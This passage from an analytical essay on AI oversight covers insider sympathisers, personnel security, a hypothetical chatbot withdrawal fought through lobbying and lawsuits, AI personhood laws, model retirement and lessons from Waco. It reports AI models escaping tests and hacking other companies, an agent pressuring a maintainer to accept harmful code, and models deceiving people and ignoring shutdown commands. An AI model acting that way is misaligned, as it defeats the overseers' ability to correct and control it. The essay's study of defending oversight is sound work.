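Separating duties means no one can complete a sensitive action alone. Nevo recommends arranging access so that no single person or small group could take a model's weights. The advantage over vetting is that the company does not need to know who is loyal.

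Random pairing adds to this protection because people can't choose who checks their work. If they could, a sympathiser who knew of another could choose her every time, and as many as one request in 100 might be handled by two sympathisers.

The hospital should require two people to loosen the agent's limits but only one to switch it off. If a shutdown also required two, a single sympathiser could block it, and about 2% of random pairs would include at least one sympathiser. The drawback is that one nervous or malicious person could shut down the agent when patients need it.

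Pairing works much better if honest people report improper requests. Suppose a sympathiser keeps asking random partners to approve something they shouldn't, until one agrees or reports her. In the clustered case, each partner has a 10% chance of being an ally. If honest partners report her half the time, she finds an ally first in about 18% of cases. If they report her only a tenth of the time, the figure is about 53%. Nevo says that some colleagues usually suspect when an insider is at work, so whether they speak up is critical.

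### Aftercare and safe dissent

Aftercare is how an employer looks after and monitors people once they have access. It can include monitoring computer use, noticing when someone is under strain, and removing access when they change jobs or leave. For staff who work closely with one AI system, it might also include asking whether they would like a break from it. AI can help by searching computer records for unusual behaviour, but the employer would then depend on one AI system to warn it about people helping another. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different suppliers check one another, which would reduce this problem but not remove it.

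Aftercare should also help prevent recruitment by outsiders. Nevo says that intelligence services seldom ask anyone to betray their values. They usually tell a story that fits what the person already believes, so the person feels they are doing the right thing. A persuasive AI system might do the same.

Ana Montes had a clerical job at the US Department of Justice and openly opposed American policy in Central America. Cuban intelligence noticed her views and recruited her, and she passed it secrets from 1985 to 2001. Her case suggests that people who disagree strongly should have a legitimate way to act on it before a recruiter offers an illegitimate one. This is better than having employers watch anyone who complains, which would teach people to hide their opinions and make them harder to discover than Montes's were.

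At an AI company, a safe channel would let an engineer who thought a model was suffering report this to someone with the power to investigate. He would need to know that he would get an answer and keep his job. This could satisfy someone whose main worry is that nobody is listening, though it might not satisfy a committed successionist, who wants the model to be free whatever the investigation finds.

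Companies also have secrets to protect. Washenko (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees who allegedly shared information with an outside AI safety group. If the allegation is true, these employees were hardly siding with AI against oversight. The firings may have discouraged leaks, but they could also make other staff more afraid to raise concerns, including concerns about a disloyal colleague.

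### The cost to trust and recruitment

Transformer's *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race* quotes Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who said that stopping foreign states from stealing models would require "extreme" measures, which he thought were incompatible in the near term with developing AI at high speed. Measures against a lone sympathiser could be milder, because she would not have a spy agency's money and skills, but they would also slow people down. Researchers with less access have to wait for colleagues, and each approval by a second person takes up that person's time.

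Security can also damage the loyalty it is meant to protect. People who feel their employer suspects them may become resentful, and talented researchers can find work elsewhere. Martin and Mercer think well-run personnel security builds trust inside an organisation, which is plausible if the rules apply to everyone, including the head of the company. Nobody seems to have measured either effect well at AI companies.

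Limited access, separated duties and honest reporting are easier to justify because they would help stop a thief or a victim of blackmail as well as a sympathiser. Questions about someone's beliefs would help only with sympathisers, and would do more to offend innocent people. A company should therefore start by controlling what people can do, and should not investigate their opinions.

### Whether a capable AI would need anyone

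One objection is that guarding against human helpers addresses the wrong danger. A sufficiently capable AI could escape on its own, so an engineer who gives it a password may add little to the risk. Recent events support this objection. OpenAI concluded from its July incident that capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that models from both companies got out of internal tests and hacked other companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say the gap between AI's power and human control is widening dangerously fast.

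The objection is strong for the most capable systems, so personnel security could never be enough by itself. It is weaker for systems that can do a lot but still get stuck. In July 2026, the agent that pressed a software maintainer to approve harmful code failed because he refused. A willing maintainer would have let the code in. OpenAI's models got far without human help, but its staff eventually detected them and quarantined the weights of the main model responsible. If one of those staff had wanted the model to stay free, the response might have been slower.

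Chin and colleagues also argue that people can lose some control to AI systems far below superintelligence. The hospital could lose control of its operating schedule to a fairly ordinary program if the engineer kept hiding the program's faults.

Human help probably matters most for AI systems of middling ability. A very weak system could do little if it escaped, and a very strong one might escape without help. A system between the two might escape only if someone helped it. Nobody knows how long AI systems will stay in that range, but even after the most advanced models no longer need help, many hospitals and companies will be running older or cheaper ones that do.

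## Effects on AI politics and law, and how institutions could respond

A faction that supports AI autonomy could weaken human oversight without breaking any law. Its members could lobby ministers, go to court and protest. Even if they failed, the delay might keep a dangerous system running for weeks. The same methods protect the public from mistaken orders, so a free country cannot simply ban them. Four American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI, and one leading developer has promised to preserve its old models. The siege at Waco in 1993 suggests that officials who treat a committed group harshly can make it more dangerous.

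### An order to withdraw Wren

*Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the American government pulled Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The model has since returned, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists it as active. A hypothetical case can show how a faction might respond to such an order.

Wren is a chatbot that holds 20 million conversations a day. Nadia talks to it every evening, Victor owns part of the company that makes it, and Ruth runs the company's research. One Monday, government testers report that Wren breaks into someone else's computer system in about one conversation in ten million, or about two a day. The regulator orders the company to withdraw Wren by Friday and delete it.

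The lobbying starts that night, when the company adds a button to the app that lets users call their representatives. TikTok tried something similar in March 2024, when Congress was considering a bill to force its sale. Calls flooded congressional offices, and a House committee approved the bill 50 to 0 the same day. Victor may achieve more by calling a minister he knows. The minister has no feelings about Wren, but he doesn't want to upset its users, so he asks the regulator to give businesses an extra week.

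Two lawsuits reach the courts on Thursday. Tom has found a lawyer to bring one in Wren's own name, which will probably fail. In 2022 New York's highest court ruled five to two that an elephant called Happy was not a person who could challenge her confinement in a zoo. Nadia and the company bring the other suit in their own names. An American judge deciding whether to freeze an order considers whether the challengers are likely to win, whether they would suffer irreparable harm without a freeze, how that harm compares with the harm of waiting, and what the public interest requires. Nadia's best argument is that the deletion the regulator has demanded can't be undone. The judge freezes the order for 14 days, during which about 28 more break-ins can be expected at the current rate of two a day.

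By the weekend, several thousand people are protesting outside the company's offices. Most want to keep a companion or a product. Tom's household is there with a megaphone. The protesters have some reason to hope, since OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days of a similar outcry. Inside, six engineers openly tell Ruth that they will not delete Wren.

The regulator, the minister, the court, the company's board and the engineers must now all act before Wren can be removed. If each has a 10% chance of stalling, the chance that at least one will stall is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If the campaign raises each party's chance to 20%, the overall chance rises to 67%. This calculation assumes that the five decide independently, but a firm minister might steady the others and a nervous one might unsettle them. Still, a faction would not need to win over the public, because one stalled party could be enough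 to delay the removal. In January 2025, for example, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law requiring TikTok to be sold or banned, but the president then repeatedly postponed enforcing it.

But if the testers had made a mistake and Wren had never broken into anything, the lobbying, lawsuits and protests would have stopped a bad order. Officials often cannot know in advance whether they are right, so hearing objections faster would be better than forbidding them.

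### Handing over control without choosing a side

People could also lose control of AI without any faction taking its side. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of America's GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour, a share that has stayed steady for over a century. If AI does most of the work, people will lose wages and bargaining power. A firm that insists on close human oversight may be too slow to compete. The firms that profit most from AI can then spend money to influence politics and culture, which makes it harder for governments to protect people's place in the economy.

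At the hospital, this could happen without anyone wanting the scheduling agent to be free. It could begin with the agent doing its job well. The manager stops checking every change because she is busy. Two human schedulers retire and the hospital doesn't replace them. Other departments connect their own systems to the agent's timetable. Five years later the off switch still works, but using it would cancel 200 operations, and nobody remembers how to plan a day by hand.

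In both cases, an official might order a shutdown and hear that it is impossible. Some evidence would help to tell the causes apart.

| What to look at | Sign of a faction | Sign of gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Response to an equally good replacement, free of charge | People still refuse | People accept it |
| Where the resistance is | Among people who know each other or love the system | Wherever the system saves the most money |
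| Reasons people give in private | The AI should continue, or humans should not decide | We can't manage without it |
| Human skills | Staff could still do the work | Staff have forgotten how |
| How the limits were loosened | Secretly, or after a campaign | Through routine approvals |

The first test is the most useful because an institution can run it deliberately. Its results will often be mixed. For example, GPT-4o's defenders cited both their relationship with the model and the lack of an equal replacement.

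The two processes can also strengthen each other. A minister might ignore Tom and his megaphone but listen to 300 hospitals that cannot run without Wren. Kulveit and colleagues list companionship among the things AI may come to provide more competitively than people do, and AI companionship could make people both dependent on AI and attached to it.

Gradual disempowerment seems the greater danger of the two, because it could continue even if every sympathiser changed their mind. But it is mostly a forecast, and labour's steady share of GDP suggests that the economic part had not begun when Kulveit and colleagues wrote about it. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

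### State laws against AI personhood

A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold rights and duties, which is how a company can own a building or lose a lawsuit. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts 12 American states where legislators have introduced bills since 2022 to deny this status to AI. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted such bills. Idaho's law came first, before ChatGPT existed, and the debate over it mostly concerned environmentalism and animal rights. The law, reproduced in *Idaho Legislation*, denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects".

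Newer bills focus on AI. Those in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would declare AI systems non-sentient, and Wisconsin's would also have barred them from marrying. Oklahoma's House passed its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, says in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* that AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would". Ohio's Thaddeus Claggett cites the doctrine that only humans are made in God's image, and adds that a talking donkey would still not be human. Most of the early sponsors were conservative, but the idea has support in both parties. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports that a Democrat, Adrielle Camuel, is introducing a bill that would also stop people from using AI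 to avoid criminal liability.

These laws change little at first, since American courts do not treat AI systems as persons. They mainly stop judges from doing so later. They would defeat the lawsuit in Wren's name but not Nadia's, and they would not make the company switch Wren off faster.

The Regulatory Review objects that such laws close the question permanently. This is an exaggeration, because legislatures can repeal their own statutes, though doing so may be politically difficult. AI Frontiers suggests that limited personhood might one day be useful. An AI agent that owned property could pay for the harm it did, and might behave better to avoid losing its money. But it might also use its property to gain power, and if AIs could vote, a company could create millions of new voters by copying its systems. AI Frontiers therefore prefers narrow bans, for instance on AI voting or on access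 to bank accounts. These would address particular dangers without requiring legislators to decide whether machines can feel.

### Pope Leo's objections to AI rights

Pope Leo XIV is the most prominent religious leader to reject AI rights. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), an address to AI scientists and others at the Vatican on 30 October, he argued that machines are tools, which have no bodies and feel neither joy nor pain. He also argued that legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, "leaving those who suffer harm to confront a faceless entity" (English translation quoted in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*).

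The second reason does not depend on the first. Someone who suspects that Wren has feelings could still worry that its maker would blame Wren for the break-ins and refuse to pay.

Leo XIV also said that AI's future is not predetermined and that people have a responsibility to guide its uses, change them and sometimes refuse them. That contradicts the claim that AI is bound to take our place. He wanted decisions about life, freedom and the use of force to stay under effective human control, and he called for international institutions with shared standards and independent supervision. His remarks don't bind any government, but they may influence many people who would never read a paper about AI.

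### How Anthropic retires its models

Among developers, Anthropic has the most detailed public policy on retiring models. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that its promises go beyond anything he has seen at other AI companies. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every model that has seen significant use for as long as the company exists, and to interview models about their retirement. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers were generally neutral about retirement but included a request for more help for users who had come to value a particular model. Anthropic then published a support page for those users.

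Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists several drawbacks of retiring models, including the loss to users attached to them and possible risks to safety and the models' welfare. The company kept Opus 3 available and gave it a weekly newsletter. The Decoder reports that critics find it increasingly hard to tell philosophical caution from marketing spectacle, though it could easily be both. Anthropic also publishes the earliest date each current model might retire, which is 9 November 2027 for Claude Fable 5.2.

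Some people think such policies do too little. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Starlight (2026) argues that many older Claude models are strongly averse to being retired, so retiring them is disrespectful. Newer models object much less, but Starlight suspects that they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company. A change in training could explain the difference just as well. If objecting and not objecting both count as signs of harm, asking the models cannot show whether they are being harmed. Starlight's argument is a clear example of lawful public advocacy.

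Others think such policies do too much. The Cipher Brief's *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026) calls AI systems "internally hollow" and warns companies not to train them to act as though they had rights or feelings.

### Whether recognising AI interests would calm people

Some people hope that taking AI interests seriously would reduce conflict. Heather Alexander and Jonathan Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that even an AI with full legal rights could have a compulsory off switch. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

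1. Some future AI might qualify as a person with a right to continue existing.
2. People have a right to protection from catastrophic harm.
3. When two rights conflict, the law balances them and requires a fair procedure.
4. Suspending the AI while storing its weights and current state would protect people, and the AI could still resume later. Deleting it would end its existence.
5. So the law could allow suspension, with regular safety reviews, even if it restricted deletion.

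Alexander and Simon add that conflict can break out when an AI or many humans think the AI's legal status is too low. They don't support rights for today's systems or recommend building systems that would deserve them.

A human sympathiser such as the hospital engineer has a strong reason to resist if he believes that switching off the agent will kill it. That reason is much weaker if he knows that the hospital will store the agent and let someone independent review the decision.

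In *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, Mossakowski and Grass (2026) propose that people gradually reduce their control over an AI as it develops into an independent subject, much as parents do with a child, and eventually negotiate with it. They fear that trying to control such a being forever would provoke it to rebel. As evidence that control is failing, they cite experiments in which models deceived people and ignored commands to shut down. But this evidence is also a reason to keep control, because models that deceive people need to be checked.

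Critics of AI rights think that recognizing them would encourage resistance to human oversight. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that today's AI systems are unlikely to be conscious because of how they are built, and that treating them as persons would be disastrous. Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark have worried that AI rights would make an off switch harder to justify. Rights would also help Tom justify hiding an AI, because he could say he was rescuing a person from execution rather than stealing a company's software.

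A right to a hearing might also cause delay, though it need not if the hearing comes after the regulator acts. In 1908 the US Supreme Court allowed Chicago to seize and destroy food that inspectors judged rotten without first hearing the owner, because the owner could sue later. A regulator could likewise suspend Wren before a hearing, without having to destroy it.

No study seems to have tested whether giving AI recognition calms its sympathisers or encourages them. But most Americans who would respect a sentient AI still want people in charge, so concern for AI does not automatically turn people against oversight. It therefore makes sense to start with measures that give nobody a veto. One such measure is storing retired models, though thieves could target the stored copies and campaigners might keep hoping for the models' return. Legal personhood is much riskier because it could give an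 AI system, or people claiming to speak for it, the power to obstruct its overseers.

### How officials confirmed a prophecy at Waco

The Branch Davidians were an offshoot of the Seventh-day Adventists who lived together near Waco, Texas. Their leader, David Koresh, claimed he alone could explain the seven seals in the Book of Revelation, which describe the end of the world. The group had stockpiled guns. On 28 February 1993, federal firearms agents raided their building, and four agents and six Branch Davidians died. The FBI then surrounded it for 51 days. On 19 April, agents pumped in tear gas, a fire broke out, and 76 people died, more than 20 of them children.

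In the fifth seal, people who have died for their faith must wait a little while until others die too. After the raid, the Branch Davidians' friends were dead and armoured vehicles were outside, so they could easily believe that the fifth seal had begun. Koresh became more convincing as the authorities showed more force. Michael Barkun, a political scientist who studies apocalyptic movements, argued that the authorities had unknowingly acted out the part that the group's beliefs gave them.

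Officials also made it harder to leave. Thirty-five people came out during the siege. More than once, after people left, FBI commanders cut off the electricity or played loud music at night, against the advice of their own negotiators. Those still inside could conclude that cooperation led to punishment.

Catherine Wessinger, a historian of religion, classes the Branch Davidians as an "assaulted" group, one that outsiders attacked because they thought it dangerous. She argues that believers seldom abandon their "ultimate concern", the goal that matters most to them, so negotiators should seek a settlement that lets them keep it. Two other religion scholars, Phillip Arnold and James Tabor, tried this by suggesting on the radio that the wait in the fifth seal might be long enough for Koresh to write down his teachings. On 14 April, Koresh promised to come out when he had explained all seven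 seals. He had already broken one promise to surrender, so the FBI thought he was stalling, and it used the gas five days later.

Nobody knows whether Koresh would have kept his word. The authorities had good reason to worry about the weapons and reports of child abuse, and an official inquiry concluded in 2000 that Branch Davidians had started the fire. But the pressure did not produce the surrender the FBI wanted, and it angered people who had never belonged to the group. Timothy McVeigh, who had visited Waco during the siege, bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City on the second anniversary of the fire, killing 168 people.

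### The Montana Freemen

In March 1996 the FBI surrounded another armed group, the Freemen, on a ranch in Montana. The Freemen denied that the federal government had any authority over them, and some were wanted for fraud. This time agents kept a low profile, asked scholars including Wessinger and Barkun for advice, and let relatives and outside mediators visit the ranch. The last 16 people surrendered after 81 days without anyone firing a shot. As part of the settlement, a state legislator took charge of documents the Freemen thought would prove their case, so they could leave without admitting they were wrong. Several later went to prison.

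The outcome of the Freemen standoff shows that officials can enforce the law against such a group without doing what it has predicted. The FBI's patience may not be the only reason it ended differently from Waco, because agents had arrested two of the Freemen's leaders at the start and no one had died in a raid.

Most people who sympathise with AI do not live together or stockpile guns, so Waco is relevant to only part of the problem. Suppose Tom has told his household that the government will kill Wren and then come for Wren's friends. An order to delete Wren would confirm the first part of his prediction, and arresting people for carrying placards would confirm the rest.

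### What the regulator could do differently

The regulator's first mistake was to demand that the company delete Wren. If it had instead ordered the company to suspend Wren and store the weights, the judge would have had less reason to freeze the order, and Tom could not have said that anyone was being killed. The regulator could also have promised a hearing within a week.

A company can give more notice of an ordinary retirement. It can publish the earliest retirement date when it launches a model, let users save their conversations, and run the old and new models side by side for a while. Notice also gives campaigners time to organise, and would give someone with access time to copy the model secretly. If a model is doing serious harm, the company should therefore take it offline first and explain why later the same day.

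The explanation should include the evidence. Nadia will probably stop listening if an official tells her Wren is only a program. She might listen to an account of how Wren broke into a hospital's computers, especially if experts from outside the government have checked it. Officials can take her view seriously without agreeing with it, much as Arnold and Tabor discussed the seals with Koresh.

People also need to be able to leave a group without humiliation. Most of the Moonies left on their own initiative, while kidnapping them sometimes made them more committed. Someone who gives up campaigning for Wren should not have to denounce her friends or fear losing a job over her old posts. The engineer who left a limit off needs a reason to admit it before anyone is hurt. One model is America's aviation safety reporting scheme, which can spare pilots a penalty if they promptly report their own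 mistakes but excludes deliberate violations. The engineer acted deliberately, so he should face some punishment, but a much lighter one for confessing early could persuade him to come forward.

Finally, authorities should act against conduct, not beliefs. Since 1969, the US government has been able to punish people for advocating lawbreaking only if they intend to cause it imminently and are likely to succeed. Tom may say that Wren should be free and publish a book about it, but he may not steal its weights, falsify a safety log or threaten the regulator's staff.

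The same rule should apply to people who oppose handing power to AI. Attacking a data centre to prevent a handover would be a crime, but arguing against a handover would not. Torres expects most of humanity to oppose giving power to superintelligent AI, and suggests that a handover could lead to conflict, as de Garis also forecast. Torres calls this a description of what might happen, and supports only debate and persuasion.

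### Who might be called a traitor

A government that feared a pro-autonomy faction could easily start calling its members traitors. They would rarely meet the legal definition. The American constitution limits treason to making war on the United States or helping its enemies, partly because English kings had used the charge against their critics. But being called a traitor could still end someone's career without a trial.

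AI welfare advocates would be obvious targets for accusations of betrayal, although many of them support oversight. Alexander and Simon defend a compulsory off switch, but a hostile politician might judge them only by the words "AI Rights" in their paper's title. Staff who disagree with their employers would also be at risk. If Ruth told the regulator that her company had hidden Wren's break-ins, the company might accuse her of betrayal, even though she would be helping human oversight.

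The loyalty programme that the US government began in 1947 is a warning. The government investigated millions of federal employees because it feared Soviet agents. The fear had some basis, since Soviet intelligence had recruited people in Washington. But investigators also asked employees about their friends and their reading. By one common estimate, the programme and its successor led to about 2,700 dismissals and 12,000 resignations by 1956, and many of these people had done nothing except hold unpopular opinions or know someone who did.

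Such treatment would also make AI systems harder to oversee. The nurse who feels sorry for the hospital's AI agent may pay more attention to it than anyone else, so she may be the first to notice it behaving strangely. If she could lose her job for feeling sympathy, she would have a reason not to report it.

One objection is that waiting for people to act is too dangerous, because copying a model might take only minutes. This is a good reason to limit what any one person can do, whatever they believe, and it may also justify turning some people away from a few sensitive jobs. The company can reasonably reject an applicant who says he would refuse to suspend Wren in an emergency, because he has told it how he would act. It has no such reason to reject someone who thinks Wren may suffer but would suspend it when ordered to and object afterwards.
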